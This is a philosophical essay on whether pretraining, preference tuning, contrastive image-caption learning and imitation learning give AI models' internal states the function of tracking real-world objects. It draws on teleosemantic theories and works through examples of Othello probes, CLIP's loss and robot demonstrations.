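Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. Different models learned very similar board features.

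Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these states have the function of carrying information about the board. The states arose because they made it possible to predict legal moves across many different games, and they are accurate or inaccurate depending on the actual state of play. This is a good argument that the network represents something more abstract than which tile names tend to follow which. The board example fits the requirement of a direct explanation better than the mug does, because the arrangement of the discs determines whether a move is legal.

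It is less clear that what the model tracks is distal. A correct list of moves completely determines the arrangement of the discs. During training, therefore, the state of the board always matched the arrangement implied by the moves so far, which is a fact about the text and the rules. As with Dretske's magnetic bacterium, selection for tracking one was also selection for tracking the other. Some of the training games were synthetic, so no players had put discs on a table. The interventions do not show which of the two the model tracks, just as suppressing F could not show whether F tracked mugs or pixels.

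In a real tournament, the discs and the written record could differ. Suppose a player puts a disc on C5 and the scorekeeper writes C4. The later moves will be legal on the real board but may be illegal on the recorded one. A network that used those moves to correct its board code would predict the rest of the game better. If such errors were common enough in training to shape the code, that would be a reason to say the code had the function of tracking the discs themselves. Ordinary text contains many similar cases, where a mistaken report is followed by sentences that make sense only if the report is wrong. In these cases, tracking the facts behind the text improves prediction, but only to the extent that later text reflects those facts.

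### Does the case extend beyond games?

Games have a fixed set of pieces, positions and moves, and rules that cover every case. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that general language models learn from much messier data, and that pretraining presumably produces world-involving content only in limited domains. In their 2026 blog post, they again call this argument the more tentative of the two.

Some evidence comes from models trained on natural text. Williams discusses a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave colour words to three language models and compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of how colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the places and dates of landmarks and events mentioned in a prompt, and found that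 activity along certain directions followed the chronological order of the events.

Williams warns against reading these results as proof that the models represent colours, places or dates. Structures that match one another are easy to find, and a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with language. If people write about violet much as they write about purple, a network that tracks how people write will place the two words close together, and its map will resemble the map of colours without colour playing any further part. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the network uses the match with the world and that this explains its success at some task. A text-only model's inputs, outputs and training data are all text, so it is hard to see what that task would be. Williams still takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the world.

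Examples in a prompt may offer another route, since a pretrained model can learn a new task from a few of them without any change to its parameters. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, the prompt paired colour words with the numbers that specify the colours on a screen, such as "cyan" with 0, 100, 100, and the model had to continue the series. They suggest that processing the examples amounts to a brief internal search for the task, which selects activity suited to a standard outside language. This seems weaker than the case of the board, because the model receives the standard as more text, the prompt contains no feedback on the model's own answer, and no change lasts beyond the prompt.

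### Facts about contexts

A rival view is that the content of a pretrained state concerns which words tend to appear together. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory, 2026) develops this view for the simple case of word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Mallory's talk of the same title at Umeå University started from Word2Vec, an early method for producing such vectors. One version of Word2Vec uses a word's vector to predict the words around it, and training adjusts the vector to improve these predictions.

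Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's. The consumer is the part of the algorithm that makes the predictions, and it can succeed only if a word's vector corresponds to the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about those contexts. They are also what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct a response, as the beaver's tail slap does.

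This also suggests a way to interpret the famous result that the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the one for "queen". Mallory argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what the embeddings represent. If embeddings represent the contexts in which words appear, the step from "king" to "queen" reflects a change in the surrounding words, and we need not suppose that the vectors represent monarchs.

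Word2Vec is a favourable case for this view because it gives each word one vector, the same in every sentence, and has no later tuning. A large language model computes new states for each passage, and these may track which character is holding the mug and whether it is still full. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to evidence that language models carry information about the entities in a text and use it to produce their output. The phrase "facts about contexts" would have to be read very broadly to cover such states. However, what they track could still be whatever a text describes, real or not.

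*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the sceptical view to large models. It argues that a pretrained model's features represent co-occurrence statistics, because the model's selection history gives them no other object. It also argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without having states directed at the world. If so, G's good answers about mugs are not evidence that it represents mugs.

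### Training for true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest more weight on what happens after pretraining. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. In the best-known form, another network first learns to predict the judges' preferences and then supplies the reward. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips that network. For one pair of answers its loss is

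L = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse)) ] ).

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before tuning. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move away from its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

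Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by how true they are. Training then strengthens states that help the model give true answers. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world, they think these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The states can keep that function even when the model makes mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness works similarly, because whether advice helps or harms someone also depends on more than words.

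Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having content and having none, when pretraining accounts for most of what language models can do. The reply, which seems right, is that content and ability are separate matters, and that quite simple organisms have states with content. But it has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. If pretraining alone happened to produce a model with exactly the same parameters as a tuned model, the states that got their content from tuning in the tuned model would lack that content in the pretrained one. The argument that tuning confers content also applies only to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy. If no comparison ever depended on a fact about mugs, tuning may not have given G any content.

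A more serious problem is that the formula contains no term for truth. The world can affect the reward only through the judge's decision about which answer is better, and that decision depends on what the judge believes. Suppose that judges make 1,000 comparisons and choose the truer answer in 950. In the other 50 they prefer a falsehood that they believe, and training makes the falsehood more probable. Agreement with the judge explains the reward in all 1,000 cases, including the 50 where truth does not. The robot's case was different, because a gripper that closed on a poster lifted nothing, whatever anyone believed about the poster.

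This is why *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that tuning redirects a model's features towards human beliefs, as expressed in the text and the judges' annotations, rather than towards the world. Cojocariu (2026) also argues, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures that evolved to feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for linguistic adequacy. Their connection to the world, on this view, derives from that of the human raters.

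Defenders can reply that the procedure uses judges' beliefs only as a means of making answers true. On this view, the judges are instructed to look for truth, and the 50 mistakes are failures of the procedure. Parents likewise correct a child's use of "dog" according to their own beliefs, and nobody concludes that the child's word refers to what the parents believe. The comparison is imperfect because the child also meets dogs, whose behavior doesn't depend on the parents' beliefs. The reply also relies on the purpose of the people who set up the training, so the system's content may come from their intentions and not from selection alone.

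Whether text can confer distal functions therefore remains in dispute. Training rewards agreement with what people write or judge, which depends partly on how things are. Both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's arguments assume that this dependence is enough to make the things themselves part of what a state was selected to track. If it is, G could have the function of responding to mugs; otherwise, G's function is only to respond to the descriptions and beliefs through which mugs affected the training.

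## Does learning from images and captions confer functions to detect objects?

A mug can affect a text-only model only after somebody has written about it. A photograph provides a causal connection that doesn't depend on a writer, because light from the mug reaches the camera whatever anyone thinks of it. On a teleosemantic theory, however, training must also have kept some internal state because of its connection to the mug. When the training data consist of captioned images, training can strengthen a state only to the extent that it helps to connect images with words.

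### Matching pictures with captions

The best-known system that learns in this way is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP's two encoders produce one vector for an image and another for a caption, and the similarity of the image and caption is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

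In each training step, the system takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity s of every image to every caption. It divides these numbers by a "temperature" τ, which controls how much small differences count. For each image, it then turns the results into probabilities over the N captions, and for each caption into probabilities over the N images. The loss is low when the true partners get high probabilities:

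L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j. Here is an invented batch of three pairs:

| | "a mug on a table" | "a bowl on a table" | "a dog in a park" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the mug | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the bowl | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With τ = 0.1, the photo of the mug gives the three captions probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. It contributes −log 0.72, or 0.33, while the photos of the bowl and the dog contribute 0.14 and 0.01. The captions contribute the same three values in a different order, so the loss is the average of the three values, 0.16. If training lowers the similarity between the photo of the mug and the caption about the bowl from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.07.

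Most of the loss in this batch came from confusing the mug with the bowl, so training favours features that separate the two, such as one for handles. If the other captions had been about a dog and a bicycle, a feature for tableware in general would have done almost as well. Large batches contain more mismatched captions that almost fit an image. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, giving more than a billion mismatched combinations in each step.

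### Writing captions instead

A model that generates captions is trained with the same loss as a text-only model, but it also receives the image as input. After "a mug on a", it can give "table" a high probability without using the image. The image helps only where it improves on what the earlier words predict. Knowing how captions usually continue doesn't help a model match images to captions, because every caption in the batch is real.

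Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write captions, but gave this up because it was inefficient. People put all sorts of text next to pictures, which makes the exact words hard to predict. The caption-writing network learned to recognise the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted the words in no particular order. Switching that simpler network from predicting words to matching images with captions made it another four times more efficient. Many later systems combine matching with caption writing by feeding the output of an image encoder into a language model that generates text.

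Next-token training can teach a model to use such an input. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied transcripts of conversations with children that include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn that the two tokens for "book" go together. After training, they gave it a note about a book, or about something else such as a toy, followed by "I love this", and compared the surprisal (−log p) of the spoken word "book" in each case. The test covered 100 nouns, each with ten templates and 99 mismatched alternatives.

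The matching note raised the probability the network gave to the word, by more than simple co-occurrence could explain. The effect also appeared when photographs replaced the notes. Wu and colleagues call this the emergence of symbol grounding, a connection between words and experience of the world. The result is good evidence that the network connects a word with another input that tends to accompany it. But a transcriber wrote the notes, and the photographs reached the network as numbers from an image encoder, so the experiment leaves open whether any state of the network has the function of tracking books.

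### The doubt about CLIP

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who defend distal content in text-only models, are more sceptical about CLIP. They accept that its states carry information about the world, since people pointed cameras at real scenes and then described them. What they find missing is the function. The loss rewards matching images with captions, and they see no obvious pressure to track features of the world beyond what this task requires, nor any standard of success apart from a correct match. They therefore consider it "doubtful" that CLIP's states refer to things in the world. If they are right, adding images to a model's training is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. (They allow that a model built on a pretrained language model may inherit content from it.)

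This is hard to reconcile with their argument about pretraining on text. They argue that next-token prediction can select for states that track the causes of text, even though it also has no standard of success beyond its own task. Similarly, matching may require tracking mugs, even if there is no pressure to track anything beyond what matching requires.

A related criticism concerns Anders Søgaard's proposal to connect a language model's vectors to those of a separate vision model with a linear map. Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, argues that similarity between two vector spaces is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that the vectors cannot have the right historical relations to the things they are supposed to refer to. The first objection also applies to CLIP, but the second is less convincing there. CLIP's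 encoders learned from scratch on paired data, so the pairing of images with captions is part of what explains their states, not something an engineer added afterwards.

### Two signs of one mug

The best reply to the doubt about CLIP comes from Dretske's example of a kangaroo rat that could detect a snake by sight or by sound. A captioned photograph seems to have the same structure. The mug causes a pattern of pixels, and it also leads a person to write the word "mug". Suppose that F is now a direction in the space that CLIP's two encoders share, and that photographs of mugs and captions about mugs both produce vectors that point in that direction. Neither the pixels nor the word is present in both cases, but a mug is a cause in both.

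The mathematics of matching supports this reply. If the encoders are flexible enough and the batches large enough, the loss is lowest when the score for image x and caption t is log [p(t | x) / p(t)], up to a constant. This compares how often the caption goes with that image and how often it occurs in general. Now suppose that the image and the caption are related only through a common cause c, such as what was on the table. Then

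p(t | x) = Σ p(t | c) × p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all possible causes. The image enters this formula only through p(c | x), the probability of each cause given the image. For example, suppose that a photograph is 90% likely to show a mug and 10% likely to show a bowl, and that people use the word "mug" in half their captions for mugs and 1% of those for bowls. The probability that the caption contains "mug" is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 45%. The graininess of the photograph is irrelevant unless it affects how likely a mug is. F still depends on nothing but pixels when the input is an image, as it must, but what makes this particular dependence useful is that it helps to estimate whether there was a mug.

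This idea is much older than CLIP. Becker and Hinton's *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992) proposed that a network could learn without a teacher if different parts of its input had "common causes in the external world". Two small networks receive different inputs, for example from vision and touch, and adjust themselves until their outputs agree. In the experiment, the inputs were neighbouring patches of random-dot stereograms. In these, each eye sees a different dot pattern, and the two together depict a surface in depth.

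Two networks can agree trivially by always producing the same number. To prevent this, Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, describe a measure that compares how closely the outputs a and b agree with how much they vary:

I = ½ log [ V(a + b) / V(a − b) ],

where V is the variance over the training examples. If each output consists of a shared signal with variance 1 and its own noise with variance 0.1, then V(a + b) is 4.2, V(a − b) is 0.2, and I is 1.52. For unrelated outputs, the two variances are equal and I is 0. The networks learned to report depth, because nothing else stayed the same from one patch to the next. A larger version also learned to estimate the depth of a patch from the two neighbours on either side, using weights of −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The ideal weights for the surfaces in question were −0.167, 0.667,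 0.667 and −0.167.

So agreement between inputs can lead a network to a hidden cause for which it had no prior concept. But the network finds depth through disparity, the shift between the left and right images, and disparity was as constant across the patches as depth. The experiment therefore has the same ambiguity as Balthazar's example, where the white patch was always the brightest in view. Requiring a common cause rules out whatever affects only one input, but not a relation, such as disparity, that is present within both.

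### The sources of correlations

Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, uses a similar mechanism to explain how brains represent kinds of things. In his theory, called SINBAD, the branches of a single cell in the cortex work rather like Becker and Hinton's networks. Each branch gets different inputs and adjusts until its signal agrees with the others, which it can do only if their inputs are correlated. Ryder calls whatever explains such a correlation its source. Water, for example, is clear, liquid and good at dissolving things because of its molecular structure. Artefacts can also be sources of correlation. Screwdrivers have similar features because of what people use them for, and the same would be true of mugs.

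Ryder doesn't claim that finding a source is enough to represent it, since the local signs of a kind explain an indicator's selection as well as the kind does. According to Ryder, Dretske conceded in correspondence that his own theory faced this difficulty for "anything distal". Ryder's solution appeals to what selected the learning mechanism. If evolution favoured the cortex because it is good at finding the sources of correlations, each cell has the function of corresponding to the source it found, not to the signs. Ryder's dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), similarly makes content depend on the cortex's design principles as well as its history of interaction with the environment. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, agrees that SINBAD explains how detectors for such sources could develop, but argues that it can account for misrepresentation without appealing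 to functions.

CLIP's learning method also has a short history of selection. Radford and colleagues tried several methods and chose the one that learned to recognise ImageNet's categories most efficiently. If a choice by engineers can confer functions, perhaps the method has the function of producing states that detect kinds of objects. But ImageNet consists of pictures and labels. A method that finds mugs and a method that finds what people label as mugs would do equally well on it where the labels are right, and the second would do better where they are wrong.

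### What the theorems prove

Several theorems make the common-cause idea precise. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider pairs of images that hidden factors produce. Some factors always have the same value in both members of a pair, and others may differ. For instance, a photograph and an altered copy may show the same object in different colours. (The paper calls the shared factors "content", which is unrelated to the content of a representation.) The encoder g has to minimise

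E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the vectors for the two members of a pair. H is the entropy of the vectors. It is highest when they are spread evenly over the available space, so this term stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector. The contrastive loss approaches this expression as the number of mismatched examples grows without limit. According to the theorem, the best encoder recovers the shared factors and nothing else, up to an invertible transformation. Its vectors therefore contain all the information about the shared factors but may mix them together, so no single direction need correspond to mugs.

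Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extend the result to pairs such as images and captions, where different processes produce the two members and each has some factors of its own. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) extends it to any number of input types. The version for images and captions makes the following assumptions:

- The shared factors are identical in the image and the caption. Every other factor either affects only one of them or has some chance of differing between them.
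- The factors determine the image by a smooth process that can be reversed, so that different combinations of factors never produce the same image. The same holds for the caption.
- All factors vary continuously, and practically any combination of values can occur.
- The encoders' output has exactly as many dimensions as there are shared factors, the data are unlimited, and training finds the best solution.

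Real captions violate most of these assumptions. For example, whether there is a mug on the table isn't a continuous matter, and captions leave a lot out. The assumption that matters most for distality is reversibility, which means that different scenes never produce the same image. Under this assumption, no poster ever looks exactly like a mug, and each fact about the scene corresponds to exactly one fact about the pixels. The theorems therefore support the claim that matching favours information about what the image and the caption share. But they don't show whether a state has the function of tracking the scene or the pixels, because they assume that the two never vary independently.

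The experiments in the two papers show what happens when the assumptions hold only roughly. Daunhawer and colleagues generated scenes and captions by computer. The captions always gave the object's shape and rough position, gave its colour unreliably, and never mentioned its rotation, the background or the lighting. The encoders discarded most of what the captions never mentioned, and kept shape and position if their output had more than three or four dimensions. Encoders with spare capacity also kept the colour and some information about the phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, however unreliable.

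It can also ignore the object altogether. In one experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, each pair consisted of two small crops of the same picture. The encoder recovered the background colour perfectly but identified the object in only 14% of cases, no better than guessing among seven types. Presumably two small crops often show different parts of the object, or none of it, but have the same background. When the researchers also distorted the colours, so that the background no longer matched, the encoder identified the object every time.

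### A watermark and a captioner

In real data, a watermark can have the same effect as the background colour. Suppose one pair in 64 comes from a photo agency that stamps its logo on every picture and puts its name in every caption, and one caption in 4,096 mentions a mug. A batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 512 from the agency and eight with mugs. For an agency photo, a feature that detects the logo narrows the possible captions from 32,768 to 512 and lowers the loss by log 64, or 4.2. For a photo of a mug, a feature that detects mugs narrows them to eight and lowers the loss by log 4,096, or 8.3. But there are 64 times as many agency photos, so the logo feature reduces the average loss about thirty times as much.

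This doesn't prove that F lacks the function of detecting mugs, because one network can have both features. The logo and the agency's name also have a common cause, the agency, so a defender of the common-cause reply can say that each feature tracks its own cause. The example is more troubling if the agency specialises in mugs. Training may then make the logo another cue for F, so that F responds to a picture of an empty shelf stamped with the logo. If F represents mugs, this response is an error. But if the caption reads "shelf for mugs", F has helped match the picture to the right caption, and training will reinforce the response.

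Besides the mug or the pixels, F could therefore represent that *the caption mentions a mug*. Dretske's argument doesn't exclude this, because a correct match always depends on the caption, which isn't a link in the chain from the mug to the image encoder. F's correlation with mugs helps with matching only because mugs tend to appear with captions that mention them, so it also fails Shea's "unmediated" requirement. This seems to me the most serious version of the doubt about CLIP, and it applies even if every caption is true.

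It also matters who wrote the caption. A photographer who drank from the mug knows about it independently of the photograph, so the mug is a common cause of the two inputs. But in some collections, such as MS-COCO, paid annotators captioned photographs of scenes they had never visited. The mug then affected the caption only through the photograph, so the nearest common cause of the two inputs is the photograph. This is like a kangaroo rat hearing the rattle from a machine that rattles whenever a camera registers a snake-like shape.

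Suppose 1,000 photographs show what looks like a mug, but in 50 of them the object is really a candle. Annotators who see only the photographs write "mug" every time. The photographers write "candle" for those 50, so training on their captions favors using some faint sign that the annotators overlooked, such as a waxy sheen. If F comes to exclude the candles as a result, a full explanation of F has to mention what the objects really were, not just what they looked like to people. Captions by people who saw the objects therefore offer better support for a distal function, but only on the points they recorded.

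Web data contain both kinds of caption, and a lot of text that describes nothing in the picture. Radford and colleagues found that many photographs in one collection of 100 million had automatic file names as titles or only camera settings as descriptions. Keeping only the pictures with titles or descriptions in ordinary English left 15 million. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) reports that how fully captions describe their images directly determines how well CLIP models trained on them transfer to other tasks.

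### What image-text models follow

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found single units in CLIP that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of the character and his written name. These "multimodal neurons", as the researchers called them, resemble the rat's internal state, since several very different signs can activate them. But when the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This was a mistake if the relevant state has the function of detecting iPods, but the state may have worked properly if its function is to help find the right caption, because a picture that contains the word "iPod" is likely to have a caption about an iPod.

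More recent tests on models that generate text also set words against pictures. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six models for the position of a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob, more or less blurred, and a sentence gave its position as an interval, more or less wide. In some trials, the image and the sentence disagreed slightly, and the answer then revealed how much weight the model gave to each. For normally distributed errors, the best weight for the image is

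w = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σᵢ²),

where σᵢ and σₜ are the typical errors of someone who uses only the image or only the text. If the image is accurate to within 0.05 and the text to within 0.10, then the image should get a weight of 0.8.

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, as one would expect if they were using both the image and the text to estimate a single position. But they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer that treats every position in the stated interval as equally likely. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 for the image may therefore mean that a model usually took its answer from the text and occasionally relied on the image, rather than combining the two each time.

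In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as by turning a banana purple, and asked the models what colour they were. The models reported the colour in the picture for 64% to 79% of the clear images. Naming the object in the question ("the banana" instead of "the object") lowered this rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the six models, naming the object had a relatively larger effect when the researchers drained colour from the image. The models' answers thus depended partly on what they had learned about such objects in general, as well as on the picture.

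Other tests remove the visual evidence completely. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which models' answers survived even total blurring of the image, which suggests that those answers never depended on the object in the picture. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, instead asked whether training with images improves answers to questions that come without any. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. They then compared four language models with versions that had gone through further training on images:

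| Language model | Accuracy with text training only | Accuracy after adding images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | 63.89% |

The average gain was 2.32 percentage points. These models are old, and even the best system in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Still, the comparison within each pair suggests that adding images to a finished language model did little to change the text it could produce about the perceptible world.

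CLIP did better on another of the study's tests, which checked whether the vector for a word such as "small" was closer to a synonym's vector than to an antonym's. It got 75% of the visual words right, the highest score of the sixteen models tested, but only 65% of the other words, where the text-only model BERT got 75%. We would expect this pattern if matching captions with pictures had shaped CLIP's text encoder. But the test doesn't show whether the look of the pictures or the things in them shaped it.

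### Why behaviour is indirect evidence

These results don't directly show what function a state has, because its function depends on why training kept it, and the tests measure only what the model does now. A state that training selected for detecting iPods could still respond to a paper label. A model could also answer correctly whenever text and image conflict, even if training had selected its states only for predicting captions.

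An answer also depends on the whole network, so one part may be right even when the answer is wrong. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of images that conflict with expectations, in which the models encoded the image correctly and the error arose later, when they produced an answer. If a model calls a purple banana yellow, a state inside it may still have responded correctly to purple.

Experiments that change the training are more informative. When von Kügelgen and colleagues distorted the colours in their cropped pictures, the encoder switched from encoding the background to encoding the object. They could therefore attribute the switch to the fact that background colour no longer helped with matching. A similar experiment could test for distal functions. Two copies of a model would learn from the same photographs of mugs and mug-shaped candles. The first copy's captions would be written by people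 who had handled the objects, and the second's by people who had seen only the photographs. If F learned to exclude the candles only in the first copy, the objects themselves, and not just their appearance, would have helped to shape it. The experiment would still leave open whether F represents the mugs or what witnesses write about them, because both copies would learn only from matching.

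## Does imitating demonstrations give a robot policy functions to detect objects?

Demonstrations depend more closely than captions on what the objects are, so a network that learns from them might acquire states with the function of detecting those objects. An annotator who labels a photograph of a candle "mug" may never notice the mistake, but someone steering a robot arm to grasp the candle by its handle will find at once that it has none. However, imitation learning scores only how well the network matches the demonstrator's movements, not whether the gripper lifted anything.

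### From a recording to a loss

A demonstration usually includes an instruction that states the goal, along with the camera images and movements (*LA4VLA*, 2026). Many policies also receive the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, which *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists as the third standard input alongside the image and the instruction.

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, is a fairly simple example. Two image encoders turn the camera image into vectors, and a small network converts these into the format that a language model, Llama 2, uses for words. The language model then produces a movement as if it were a short piece of text. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256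 bins and treats each bin as a token. The loss for one step is

L = −(1/7) × Σ log p(aₖ | x, ℓ, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁),

where x is the image, ℓ is the instruction, and aₖ is the bin that contains the demonstrator's value for the k-th number. This is the loss for next-token prediction again, with movements in place of words.

Suppose the gripper can move up to 5 cm to either side in one step, so each bin is about 0.4 mm wide, and the demonstrator's movement falls in bin 140. The formula penalizes probability that the network assigns to bin 141, about 0.4 mm away, as much as probability it assigns to bin 3, more than 5 cm away. It has no term for the distance between bins or for whether the fingers closed around the handle.

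Other policies output the numbers directly, and training reduces the distance between their movements and the recorded ones. But a policy with a lower loss can still succeed less often. For example, half the demonstrators might grip a wide mug by the left side of its rim, 3 cm from the centre, and half by the right side. A policy that always grips the right side matches the demonstration half the time and is 6 cm off otherwise, so its average squared error is 18 cm². A policy that always aims for the centre is 3 cm off every time, so its average squared error is 9 cm². The second policy has half the loss, but its gripper misses the rim and closes on nothing. Many newer policies avoid this failure by learning the whole range of demonstrated movements instead of their average, but their loss still compares movements with recordings.

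Most vision-language-action models learn in this supervised way, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). By late 2026, supervised training was often one of several stages. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) has separate sections on supervised training, which turns a general model into a working policy, and reinforcement learning, which improves the policy using the outcomes of its actions.

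### The claim that training selects for success

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that a robot body is enough to give a network's states distal content. On their view, a language model that only picks commands for a robot, as in Google's SayCan, gains nothing, because the results of its commands never change it. They are more optimistic about models that learn to produce the movements themselves. In the 2025 version of their paper, they discuss OpenVLA and the related systems RT-2 and RT-X, and argue that training on robot actions plausibly gives internal states new functions. Such training, they argue, selects states that carry information about features of the world "precisely because doing so improves performance on the physical tasks". In a 2026 blog post, they extend the claim to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. They write that at least some states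 in these models are "selected and stabilized" because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result.

This description is inaccurate for the imitation stage. OpenVLA performs no physical tasks while it learns from demonstrations, so a state persists because it made the recorded movements more probable, not because OpenVLA performed a task well. If a demonstrator knocks the mug over in 50 of 1,000 recordings, training makes those movements more probable too.

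The claim might still be true for an indirect reason. The demonstrator's hand went where it did because the mug was there, so a network can predict the hand better if it tracks the mug. How much better depends on how much the mug's position varies between demonstrations. If that position has a standard deviation of σ, a policy that ignores the mug and always aims for the average position has a mean squared error of σ², which is 1 cm² for σ = 1 cm and 100 cm² for σ = 10 cm. A policy with a state that locates the mug to within about 0.5 cm has an error of about 0.25 cm² in both cases. Imitation can therefore favour such a state strongly if the mug's position varies widely, but hardly at all if the mug is always in the same place.

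Unlike captions of still photographs, demonstrations also record the results of actions. The demonstrator lifts if the grasp holds, and opens the gripper and tries again if the handle slips. The gripper's fingers stop about a centimetre apart when they close on a handle, but meet when they close on a poster. A policy that receives the distance between the fingers as input can use this difference to predict whether the demonstrator will lift or retry, so training may favour a state that tracks whether the gripper is holding something.

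It remains unclear whether such states have the function of tracking the mug and the grip, or only of tracking what the demonstrator is about to do. Shea requires that a correlation explain success without relying on a further correlation, and whether F's correlation with mugs meets this requirement depends on what counts as success. If success is lifting mugs, the correlation explains it directly, but the policy lifted no mugs in training. If success is matching the demonstrator, the correlation helps only because demonstrators reach for mugs, which is a further correlation.

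A reader of the blog post raised the opposite worry, that the standard is too easy to meet. They argued that the internal states of any PID controller, a simple feedback device such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, are also selected for guiding successful behaviour. A teleosemantic theorist could accept that the controller has states with functions. But the comparison fits robot policies poorly, because an engineer who tunes a controller keeps the settings that held the oven at the right temperature. Those settings therefore have a history of success that a policy trained purely by imitation lacks.

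### Keeping only the demonstrations that worked

Developers often discard failed demonstrations, which gives defenders of the claim a better argument. Suppose demonstrators make 1,000 attempts to lift a mug, 900 succeed, and the developers delete the recordings of the other 100. Each remaining recording is in the data because somebody lifted a real mug. The developers have therefore selected the data for success before they train the network.

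We can write this into the loss. Let Rᵢ be 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed. Up to a constant, the loss on the filtered data is

L = −Σᵢ Rᵢ × Σₜ log p(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ, ℓᵢ),

where t numbers the steps of an attempt and a now stands for a whole movement. Deleting a recording has the same effect as multiplying its contribution by zero, so the formula now includes a term for success. One simple method of learning from rewards uses the same expression. The difference is that there the network makes the attempts, and its own states help to bring about the results. Here a person made them, and F contributed to none of the 900 lifts.

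On Millikan's theory this seems to matter a lot, because no consumer in the network had used F to lift anything. Shea's suggestion that cultural evolution may stabilise copied behaviour in a group is more favourable to the defenders. A filtered data set is a little like a fishing technique that a village has passed down because it catches fish, and a novice's first cast with that technique arguably already has the function of catching fish.

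This analogy works better for movements than for internal states. The village preserved a way of casting, but each novice has to find cues for when and where to cast, and the technique's past success did not select those cues. Similarly, a demonstrator may have judged the mug's position from its shadow, while F depends on the texture of its glaze. The filter kept recordings in which the demonstrator's cues worked, and training kept F because F predicted the movements in those recordings.

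Filtering also removes the recordings that would best teach the network to distinguish mugs from signs of mugs. If 80 of the failed attempts were reaches for a life-size poster of a mug, deleting them leaves no posters in the data, so the network isn't trained to treat a poster differently from a mug. A defender can say this affects only how reliable F is, because success in every remaining recording still required a mug.

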